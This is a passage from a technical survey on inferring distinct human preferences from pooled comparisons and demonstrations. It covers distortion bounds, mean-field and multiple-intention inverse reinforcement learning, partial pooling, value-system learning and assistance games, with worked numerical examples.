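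Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible rewards for each response, and this range tends to be wider when people disagree. Scoring each response by the bottom of its range reduced the 25.1% to 20.3% in one version of the method and 13.4% in another. The reward's accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. Scoring this way is a sensible precaution when some people see a response as dangerous, but it does not recover any one person's preferences or the average across people. It could also penalise a response that a minority badly needs.

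### How much welfare pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility people can lose when an alignment method learns from comparisons. The measure is the method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had. In the paper's model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone follows the logit choice rule with the same β.

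If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. Suppose people choose an option worth 1 to them over an option worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. Then β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

The proof uses a case in which the observer cannot identify the best option. With β at 4.6, suppose 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from option A and nothing from any other option. The remaining 97.7% get 0.01 from every option except A. The two groups' choices balance, so every pair of options splits 50:50 in the pooled data. The observer therefore cannot distinguish A from the other options, even though A's average utility is 0.023 and each of the others averages 0.0098. Data from more people would not help, because the observer would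 only become more certain of the 50:50 splits.

The pooled reward used in RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If the system can choose any response, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 when β is 4.6. But developers usually keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The fit is least accurate for pairs that people rarely compared, and the restriction may force the system to choose between those responses.

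Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower limit with or without this restriction. Without learning a reward, it looks for a lottery over responses that no other permitted lottery beats on average. In the three-response example, it would always choose A, which wins a majority against both alternatives. But it returns only a policy, so it provides even less information about individuals than a pooled reward does.

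The worst losses require people to choose very consistently. In the two-response example, rescaling the preference for B from 10 to 1 reduces the preference for A from 1 to 0.1. The average utilities are then 0.4 for B and 0.06 for A, so choosing A gives a distortion of 6.7. The pooled fit ranks A above B only when β is above about 16 on this scale, at which point people with a strong preference almost never choose against it.

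A system can do better if it knows something about each user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, still using only one comparison per person. The system must observe which groups each user belongs to, perhaps from account settings. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method still pools the people within each group, so it helps only if group membership is related to their tastes.

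### Very large populations

A mean-field game models a very large population of identical agents. Each agent responds only to the mean field, which is the share of the population in each state. In equilibrium, the agents' common policy is a best response to the mean field, and the agents reproduce that mean field when they all follow the policy.

Early IRL methods for mean field games treated the whole population as one decision-maker, with the mean field as its state, the agents' common policy as its action, and the population's average reward as its reward. Single-agent IRL could then infer this average reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that this works only if the agents fully cooperate, because selfish agents generally don't maximise the average.

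Suppose the river road costs a commuter 30, and the motorway costs 10 plus 40 times the share of commuters who use it. If each commuter minimises their own cost, in equilibrium half of them take the motorway and both roads cost 30. If they instead minimised the average cost across all commuters, only a quarter would take the motorway and the average would be 27.5. An observer who sees half of them on the motorway and assumes that they are minimising the average would conclude that the multiplier for crowding is 20 instead of 40, because an even split would minimise the average if the multiplier were 20.

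Chen and colleagues correct this by estimating the mean field from individual trajectories and holding it fixed. They then look for a reward under which the observed policy is an individual's best response. In the example, commuters use both roads only if the two cost the same, so 10 plus half the crowding cost must equal 30, which gives the correct crowding cost of 40.

MFIRL was tested on five simulated problems with 100 agents each. In the three problems where agents were not cooperating, the rewards it learned led to nearly the same behaviour as the true rewards, but those learned by the population-level method did not. Both methods did well on the two cooperative problems, though MFIRL needed fewer recordings. Each game provided 100 individual trajectories for MFIRL, but only one trajectory of the whole population for the population-level method.

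The theory behind MFIRL is weaker than the results suggest. Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the true reward is one of the method's solutions, but not that it is the only one. If the observer also didn't know the motorway's basic cost of 10, many combinations of basic and crowding costs would fit the commuters' behaviour.

The "individual-level" reward is also that of a representative agent, since the model assumes that all agents are identical. Suppose half the commuters would take the motorway however crowded it was, and the other half would never take it. The mean field would be the same, so MFIRL would still infer a crowding cost of 40, although crowding would not affect anyone's choice. A city that relied on this figure would wrongly expect a wider motorway to attract more drivers.

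*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the earlier assumption that every demonstration has the same objective. It adds a hidden variable that represents the objective behind a demonstration, so the method can infer different rewards for different but similarly structured tasks.

### What one choice per person leaves out

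Suppose that everyone in one population picks A over B 60% of the time, while in a second population 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. If each person chooses once, A wins 60% of the time in both populations, and no amount of this data can distinguish them. If each person chooses twice, their two choices agree 52% of the time in the first population (0.6² + 0.4²) and every time in the second.

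Two choices per person can reveal that people differ without showing what they want on average. Consider two further populations, with β at 1 for everyone:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of people choose A | 90% of the time | 10% of the time |
| 80% of people choose A | 40% of the time | 60% of the time |
| A wins a single choice | 50% | 50% |
| A wins twice in a row | 29% | 29% |
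| A wins three times in a row | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| Average reward gap in favour of A | 0.115 | −0.115 |

If each person makes only one or two choices, the two populations produce identical data, even though A is better on average in the first population and B is better on average in the second. The data differ only once each person makes a third choice.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) generalises this. If a person chooses A with probability p, the probability of any particular sequence of d choices is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Pooling d choices from each of many people therefore reveals only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ. The average reward gap is the average of ln(p/(1 − p))/β, which is not a polynomial in p, so two populations can match on all d averages and still differ in which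 option has the higher average reward.

One of their estimators scores each person by H(wins for A) − H(wins for B), where H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) is 0, then divides the average score by β. For both populations in the table, the estimate is zero with two choices per person. With three, it is 0.008 for the first population and −0.008 for the second, so the signs are right but both values are far too close to zero.

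The number of repeated choices needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect. Halving the gap adds a roughly fixed number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that this rate is the best possible. One of their algorithms varies the number of comparisons per person, and in simulations it needed an average of between 1 and 2.24. Collecting enough repeats is therefore feasible in principle, but few datasets contain many. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average, and users rarely have a reason to repeat a comparison.

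These results assume that everyone has the same known β and that each person's repeated choices are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, a population of nearly indifferent people will look like one with fixed and opposite preferences.

Demonstrations often contain many choices by the same person, and methods for separating people's preferences can use this. A single taxi trip includes dozens of turns, and a driver makes many trips. But an observer who pools the trips without recording who drove them loses most of the information about which choices were made by the same driver.

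## Recovering distinct preferences from mixed demonstrations

Suppose a city knows only that four commuters, over ten evening drives each, took the motorway 10, 9, 5 and 5 times. Pooling the 40 drives gives 29 motorway trips, or 72.5%, which implies a reward gap of about 1 in favour of the motorway if β is 1. But the individual records look more like two commuters who strongly prefer the motorway and two who don't mind which road they take. Multiple-intention IRL is designed to recover these separate rewards. It needs several choices from each person, because one choice each can't show whether people's preferences differ.

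### Mixture models and expectation-maximisation

The usual approach assumes that there are K reward functions and that each produced some share ρₖ of the records. The probability of a trajectory τ is then

P(τ) = ρ₁P(τ | w₁) + ρ₂P(τ | w₂) + … + ρ_K P(τ | w_K),

where P(τ | wₖ) is its probability under the reward with weights wₖ, for example from maximum entropy IRL. If the observer knew which reward had produced each trajectory, ordinary IRL could fit the rewards one at a time. If the observer knew the rewards, Bayes' rule would give the probability that each had produced a given trajectory. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

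The expectation step calculates the probability that trajectory τ came from reward k:

uₖ(τ) = ρₖP(τ | wₖ) / Σ ρⱼP(τ | wⱼ), with the sum running over all K rewards.

A trajectory might have a likelihood of 0.08 under reward 1 and 0.02 under reward 2. If each reward accounts for an equal share of the demonstrations, the probability that the trajectory came from reward 1 is 80%. If the shares are 0.2 and 0.8, the probability is 50%, because multiplying each likelihood by its share gives 0.016 for both rewards.

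The maximisation step sets each share ρₖ to the average of uₖ over all trajectories. It then refits the weights wₖ to maximise Σ uₖ(τ) ln P(τ | wₖ), which is ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL with each trajectory counted in proportion to uₖ. (*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) prints this objective without the logarithm.) With linear rewards, the expected feature totals under each fitted reward therefore match the uₖ-weighted average in the data.

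Suppose the first guess for the four commuters is that they come from two equally large groups, one taking the motorway 80% of the time and the other 60%. The commuter with ten motorway trips then has a 95% probability of belonging to the first group, the one with nine has 87%, and the two with five have 12% each. Refitting changes the motorway rates to 90% and 54%. After another round they are 95% and 51%, and further rounds barely change them. With β at 1, these rates correspond to reward gaps of about 3 and 0, which describe the commuters much better than the pooled gap of 1.

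### Why the starting point matters

If both groups start with the same motorway rate, every commuter belongs equally to both. Refitting then gives both groups a rate of 72.5%, and further rounds of EM change nothing. Less obviously bad starting points can also lead to poor solutions, because each round only improves on the fit from the previous one.

Snoswell and colleagues' method, LiMIIRL, gives EM a better starting point. It first groups trajectories with similar feature totals using a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means, which repeatedly assigns each trajectory to the nearest of K centres and updates the centres until they stop moving. It then fits a reward to each cluster and runs EM from there. They prove that if the clusters are well separated, this starting point is close to a solution EM would converge to.

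They tested it on 100 simulated grids with lanes of different materials, such as water, dirt and grass. Each agent wanted to cross the grid while keeping to its favourite of three materials. The table shows averages for new trajectories, and lower is better in every column. Return lost measures how much worse off agents would be if they followed the learned rewards instead of the true ones, after pairing the two sets of rewards as favourably as possible.

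| Starting point | EM rounds | Misfit to the data | Clustering error | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| LiMIIRL | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True groups given | None | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

LiMIIRL did about as well as a method that knew the true groups. EM with random starts fitted the data almost as well but lost nearly twice as much return, so a good fit doesn't show that it has found the right groups.

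Snoswell and colleagues also applied LiMIIRL to taxi journeys in Porto, Portugal. It reduced the average number of EM rounds from 3.3 to 1.2 but did not improve the fit. They concluded that 85–90% of drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits, while the rest preferred other areas or types of road. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the researchers could not check whether these groups were correct.

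### How many groups?

EM requires the number of groups, K, in advance. The best achievable likelihood never falls when K increases, so the observer needs a rule for when to stop adding groups. The observer can test each K on data not used for fitting, or use the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts ½ ln n from the log-likelihood for each parameter, where n is the number of observations.

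For the four commuters, a second group raises the log-likelihood by about 3.0 and adds two parameters, a motorway rate and a share. If n is the number of commuters, the deduction is ln 4, or 1.4, and the second group is worth adding. If n is the number of evenings, the deduction is ln 40, or 3.7, and it isn't. With so few data, the number of groups depends on how n is counted, which has nothing to do with what the commuters want.

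Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the number of groups change during fitting. They use a prior called the Chinese restaurant process, after the image of customers who are more likely to sit at crowded tables. When the method reconsiders one of M trajectories, the prior probability that it belongs to an existing group is

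Mₖ / (M − 1 + α),

where Mₖ is the number of other trajectories in the group. The probability that it starts a new group is α / (M − 1 + α), so a larger α favours more groups. The method multiplies these probabilities by the trajectory's likelihood under each reward and draws an assignment at random. It also removes empty groups. All groups share a neural network that turns states into reward features, and each has a further network that turns the features into its own reward.

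### Clustering before inferring rewards

In EM, two trajectories are similar if the same reward would make both likely. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert instead group trajectories by how the agents move, and infer rewards only afterwards (*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

CoMI-IRL trains a neural network to summarise each trajectory as a list of numbers. The network processes every trajectory twice, with different units randomly switched off each time. Training makes the two summaries of the same trajectory more similar and the summaries of different trajectories less similar. It also moves each trajectory's summary closer to those of its own segments. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for tightly connected groups, without needing the number of groups, K, in advance. Finally, it runs single-reward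 IRL on each group.

Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations of each behaviour. They compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns the groups and rewards together and must be given K and a few labelled demonstrations. The table shows how well the clusters matched the true behaviours, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| Robot task | True number of behaviours | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct K | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 |
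|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

Ordinary k-means also scored 1.00 on Pusher and Hopper when it had the correct K, so those two tasks are easy. The results for Reacher and Walker are better evidence for the method.

In Reacher, a robot arm moves its fingertip to one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters because it split the demonstrations for each target by which way the elbow bent. Mone and colleagues count this as an advantage because it reveals structure that the experimenters had not specified and lets a user choose how the arm should move. But the true reward depended only on the fingertip's distance from the target, so 12 clusters is twice the number of distinct preferences behind the demonstrations.

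The split also made the learned rewards worse. Mone and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. The average distance was 0.71 for CoMI-IRL's individual clusters and 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K. Taking the higher of the two elbow clusters' rewards for each target reduced CoMI-IRL's distance to 0.54, but someone with only the demonstrations would first have to work out which clusters share a target.

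### A shared goal with different styles

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, deal with differences in style by giving every demonstrator the same task reward and adding a separate reward for each strategy:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

Here R₀ is the shared task reward, Sᵢ is the reward for strategy i, and αᵢ sets how much the strategy matters. Training penalises large values of Sᵢ, which favours explaining as much behaviour as possible with R₀. In Reacher, R₀ could capture the fingertip's distance from a target, and Sᵢ the direction of the elbow. The method requires a strategy label for each demonstration.

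Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with 20 strategies such as leaning the pole left or right. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a single reward fitted to all the demonstrations. The strategy rewards had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.64 when a standard method learned from each strategy separately. Sharing information therefore improved the estimates of both what the strategies had in common and how they differed.

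They also asked ten people to guide a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. The robot learned all three and hit 83% of the balls. But the researchers had told participants which stroke to use, so the strategy rewards in this test reflect those instructions rather than each person's preferences.

### Partial pooling

When the data record who made each choice, the observer doesn't need to guess the groups. Fitting a separate model to each person preserves their differences, but the estimates are unreliable if each person provides little data. Partial pooling moves each person's estimate towards the population average, and moves it further when that person's data are scarce or noisy.

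Suppose people's weights on a riverside kilometre are normally distributed around a known average, and each observation of a person gives a noisy measurement of their weight. The best estimate combines the person's own average with the population average, giving their own average a weight of

population variance / (population variance + noise variance / n),

where n is the number of observations. With a population variance of 1, a noise variance of 4 and four observations, this is 1/(1 + 4/4), or 0.5. If the person's own average is 2.5 and the population average is 0.5, the estimate is 1.5. One observation would get a weight of 0.2, and sixteen would get 0.8.

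With four observations, the expected squared error is 1 if the observer uses only the person's own average, and also 1 if the observer gives everyone the population average. Partial pooling halves it to 0.5. (Choices don't measure reward weights this directly, so IRL methods have to fit the population and the individuals together, but the principle is the same.)

### Shared features and personal weights

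Partial pooling works better if the observer can describe each person with a few numbers. For example, everyone can share a set of reward features φ while person i has their own weights wᵢ, so that rᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ · φ(s, a). The observer can then learn the features from everyone's data and estimate only the weights from each person's choices. This doesn't require people to belong to a small number of types.

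In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to policies. They consider many people who act in the same environment but have different rewards, and aim to predict what each would do if the environment changed, for example if a train line closed. Their model expresses the log odds of person i choosing action a over a reference action in state s as a weighted sum of k functions that everyone shares. They then use a version of Cao and colleagues' formula to turn the log odds into rewards.

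This lets the method predict choices it never observed. Suppose three commuters differ only in their taste for speed, so k is 1. At one junction, their log odds of choosing the faster road are 1, 2 and 3. At another junction, the first two have log odds of 0.5 and 1, and nobody has seen the third commuter there. The pattern implies log odds of 1.5 for her, so she should choose the faster road 82% of the time. If she avoids that junction for a reason of her own, the prediction could be badly wrong.

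When there is more than one taste to recover, the people observed in each state must differ in all the relevant ways. If everyone who passes a junction cares equally about speed and cost, we can't learn from their choices how someone who cares only about cost would behave there. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting data on the most informative people from some states. The errors grew mainly in the direction those people had helped to identify, and deleting the same amount of other data had less effect.

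They compared methods in simulations of motorway driving, navigation through four rooms and a recommender system. The table gives results for 128 people who made 500 decisions each. It shows the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a person had never visited but others had.

| Method | Driving | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared functions, personal weights | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
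| Each person separately | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four groups | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Sharing clearly helped, and personal weights worked better than groups in two of the three environments. This is expected, since the simulated people's tastes varied along four dimensions instead of falling into four types. The method was also 4 to 13 times faster than fitting each person separately, because the slow step runs once for each shared function instead of once for each person.

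The method doesn't remove the ambiguity in each person's reward. To get a unique answer, Tran and colleagues assume that a specified average of the rewards for the actions in each state is known and the same for everyone. They also fix the equivalent of β at 1 for everyone. Comparing the sizes of two people's rewards would therefore depend on assumptions that the people's behaviour can't confirm. They tested the method only on simulated people and leave validation on real behaviour to future work.

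### Giving the features a meaning

Multi-objective IRL tries to learn features that correspond to separate goals, such as safety and comfort, from experts who weigh the goals differently. We can't identify the goals from the experts' behaviour alone. Suppose a driver's reward is 3 × speed + 1 × scenery. The same reward can be written as 2 × (speed + scenery) + 1 × (speed − scenery). Any driver's reward can be rewritten using these two combinations, so even observing drivers with very different weights would not reveal that speed and scenery are the real goals. Both pairs of features give the same predictions, but the choice between them matters if the system has to explain that one person cares more about safety than another.

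Additional information about each goal can settle this. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a value's grounding, which is how far each action promotes it in a particular setting, and an agent's value system, which is the weight the agent puts on each value. They learn both, using simulated firefighters and a simulated road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the road network, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, choosing it doesn't show whether someone cares about speed or comfort.

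*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to groups. It assumes that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means but rank the values differently. Its algorithm, SVSL-P, therefore learns one grounding for everyone and a set of weights for each group.

Each agent compares two trajectories instead of giving demonstrations, first overall and then with respect to each value. For example, a firefighter might judge that one rescue was more professional but prefer the other overall. The comparisons for each value define what that value means, so the overall comparisons can determine how much weight the agent gives each one.

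SVSL-P uses a form of EM that assigns each agent entirely to the group whose weights best predict its comparisons. It then updates the grounding and the weights, favouring solutions that predict agents' preferences well and whose groups differ from each other. Meanwhile, it trains a policy for each group and asks agents to compare examples of the new behaviour. An earlier version without these extra comparisons learned rewards that led to incompetent policies.

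Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL-P on two simulated societies:

- Fifteen firefighters had to balance professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives at all costs. There were five value systems, each held by three agents.
- Twenty-eight drivers had to balance reaching their destination, the safety of pedestrians and the comfort of the ride. There were 14 value systems, each held by two agents.

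Each agent made 200 overall comparisons and 200 for each value, half of which the researchers kept for testing. The results are averages over ten runs.

| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| True value systems | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Agents' overall preferences predicted correctly | 97% | 91% |
| Judgements about each value predicted correctly | 95–97% | 75–89% |
| Disagreement between the two most similar groups | 5% | 4% |

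The main comparison method, which does not look for groups while it learns, predicted 92% of the firefighters' preferences and 89% of the drivers'. SVSL-P's advantage was larger for the meanings of some values, such as comfort, where it predicted 75% of judgements and the other method predicted 65%.

The method merged the drivers' 14 value systems into at most six groups, but its predictions remained accurate because many of the value systems lead to similar preferences. The groups are a useful summary of a society but discard most of the differences between its members. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also report that in the firefighter test, only 47% of the groups' weights produced policies on the true Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one value without getting worse on another. The other policies were usually close to it.

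The assumption that people agree on what values mean may be the hardest to satisfy outside a simulation. If some people take fairness to mean equal shares and others take it to mean rewarding effort, a single grounding would misrepresent at least one side. The simulated agents shared the same true grounding, so the experiments do not test this kind of disagreement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had already tested the framework on real data, but only for single decisions.

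### When clusters reflect something other than preference

Trajectories may cluster together for reasons unrelated to the demonstrators' preferences. Snoswell and colleagues note that a Porto taxi driver might take a cheaper or faster route because the passenger asked for it. Because the algorithm is given only the route, it would treat the passenger's preference as the driver's. Their features also included the part of the city, so an apparent preference for the eastern suburbs could partly reflect where passengers needed to go.

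Differences in skill can have the same effect. IRL usually assumes the same transition probabilities for everyone, so a commuter who wants to take the river road but often misses the turning in the dark would look like one who prefers the motorway. People who choose less reliably can also form a separate group. Suppose one group's fitted weights are −0.5 per minute and +0.5 per riverside kilometre, and another's are −0.2 and +0.2. The second group may care less about both, or it may have the same preferences but choose less reliably, with a β of 0.4 instead of 1. It is therefore risky to conclude that two groups want different things when one group's weights are a multiple of the other's.

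The best way to separate people's preferences from their circumstances is to record the circumstances and observe the same people when those circumstances change. If a taxi driver's route changes with each passenger's request, the request explains the route better than the driver's taste. Clustering the trajectories more accurately would not help, as the elbow clusters in Reacher show.

### Minorities absorbed into larger groups

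The shares in a mixture model make small groups harder to detect. In the earlier example, a trajectory that was four times as likely under reward 1 had an 80% chance of belonging to that group when the groups were equal. If reward 1 describes only 5% of people, the chance falls to 17%. A method that assigns each trajectory entirely to its most probable group would add it to the majority's data. This shrinks the minority group further and leaves less evidence for estimating its reward.

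The Chinese restaurant process has a similar bias. Suppose that α is 1 and that, of the other 99 trajectories, 90 belong to one group and 9 to another. The smaller group is a better explanation for the remaining trajectory only if that trajectory is more than ten times as likely under the smaller group's reward as under the larger group's. A new group is a better explanation only if the trajectory is more than 90 times as likely under the new reward as under the larger group's.

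These priors are reasonable when the evidence is weak, and more data from each person can overcome them. If a person from the 5% group provides five independent trajectories, each four times as likely under reward 1, the probability of assigning them correctly rises to 98%, from 17% with one trajectory. Snoswell and colleagues found that LiMIIRL could handle groups of unequal size in their simulated grids. The greater dangers are having few observations per person and setting K too small, which forces some groups to merge.

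Partial pooling can make estimates less accurate for unusual people. In the example with four observations, it halves the average error across the population, but for someone whose true weight is 3 away from the population average, it raises the expected squared error from 1 to 2.5. Shared features can also work poorly for unusual people, because the k shared functions may not capture a taste that only a few people have.

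Average accuracy can hide poor predictions for a few people. SVSL-P predicted 91% of the drivers' preferences on average, but it would have the same average if it predicted 95% for 26 of the drivers and only 40% for the other two. Reporting the accuracy for the worst-predicted people would reveal such a gap, and would matter for any system that later combines the groups' rewards into one decision.

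### People who change their aims

Most of these methods assume that a reward stays fixed, either throughout a trajectory or for as long as the observer watches a person. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 95% of evenings in the first half of the year and 5% in the second, perhaps because she started collecting a child from a school by the river. Over the whole year, she takes the motorway half the time, which looks like indifference.

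Assigning each trip to a group separately would reveal the change, but it ignores the fact that one person made all the trips. A hidden Markov model uses this fact by assuming that a person's current aim usually carries over to the next trip. Suppose the commuter was clearly following reward 2 yesterday and people keep the same aim 90% of the time. If today's trip has a likelihood of 0.08 under reward 1 and 0.02 under reward 2, there is only a 31% chance that it reflects reward 1, but a few more trips like it would make a change of aim the better explanation. Hausladen and colleagues made the same assumption in the model they fitted to public goods games, in which players switched between cooperating and defecting.

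CoMI-IRL can add new behaviours without starting again. Mone and colleagues trained it on some of the behaviours, then introduced the rest and updated the clusters. It found the correct number of clusters for Reacher (counting the elbow positions separately) and Pusher, but too many for Hopper and HalfCheetah. If the data don't record who produced each trajectory, a new cluster could mean that someone has changed their aims or that someone new has arrived. A city planning for next year's commuters would need to know which, because it should stop counting a commuter's old preference if that commuter's aims have changed.

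## When people know the system is learning from them

The methods described so far assume that people behave as they would if nobody were learning from them. But a commuter who knows that the city will use her trips to set the traffic lights has a reason to choose her route differently. She gains by teaching the system what she likes if it serves only her, but she may gain by misleading it if it also serves people who want something else.

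### Teaching a robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as two players in a Markov game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have. Researchers now usually call this kind of game an assistance game. The robot tries to satisfy the person's wants rather than adopt them as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get her coffee.

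In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is acting as she would alone would conclude from the two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It would then make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same calculation shows that making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or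 about 0.45 and 0.55.

The usual IRL assumption therefore does not hold for someone who is teaching. The robot in the example makes the right decision, but its estimate of θ is slightly wrong. If it took her teaching into account, it would infer only that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a grid while it learned by maximum entropy IRL. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An "instructive" demonstrator visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. It did best when it assumed a moderate β, because different rewards predict much the same behaviour when β is very low or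 very high. Because the demonstrators were programs, the experiment shows how people ought to teach such a robot but doesn't test whether they teach that way.

### How far assistance games can be solved

An assistance game is hard to solve because the robot has to plan around its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to a planning problem for one agent with hidden information. The robot's current probabilities for the possible rewards contain everything it needs from the past. This simplifies the problem greatly, but planning with hidden information is still intractable in general.

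*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which limits its relevance to real users.

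*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives the first goal a probability of 20%. Someone acting as if alone would always place a block at the side for the first goal, but only half the time for the second. When the robot sees a block placed at the side, it raises the probability of the first goal to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. The second goal is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top. A person with the first goal cannot achieve it, and a higher β would not help.

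Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person chooses her action to show it her goal. If she wanted the second goal, she would start with the top block, which fits no other goal. So if she starts with a block at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first goal. She can place the blocks for the second goal equally well in either order, so signalling this way doesn't make her plan worse. In games with this property, the method finds an optimal pair of policies in a single round of reasoning.

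The robot can do worse, however, if the person is not trying to inform it. Someone who wants the second structure and picks an order at random will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong thing. With the probabilities above, it would fail 40% of the time, while the robot that assumes people act as if alone would fail 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge this criticism and reply that their robot at least gives people more control over what it does.

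The largest assistance game so far is a version of the video game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps someone build a house without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The method trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search for useful actions. In simulations, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the actions the simulated person needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241.

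Real people rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant had learned to treat corrections as information, so when someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way.

Laidlaw and colleagues solved the game only for the assistant, which they trained against a fixed model of the person. Models of the person that simply maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly and built too fast, finishing at least 99% of the house in ten minutes when real people finished 80%. They got better results by combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions. The poor performance of the reward-maximising models is a concern for IRL in general, which usually assumes that people maximise reward with some noise.

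*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the approach to conversation by treating messages as actions in an assistance game, so that a language model can decide when a clarifying question is worth asking.

### Several people with different aims

When a system serves several principals, they no longer all share its objective. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards, while each person cares only about their own. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis five months later in a second paper with the same main title.

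Suppose the robot matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations, as maximum entropy IRL does when it fits one reward to pooled data. One person demonstrates 10 units of some feature, and a second person wants the robot to collect 4. If she demonstrates 4, the average is 7. To bring the average down to 4, she would have to demonstrate −2, which is impossible. But she can bring it down to 5 by demonstrating 0, as if she wanted none of the feature.

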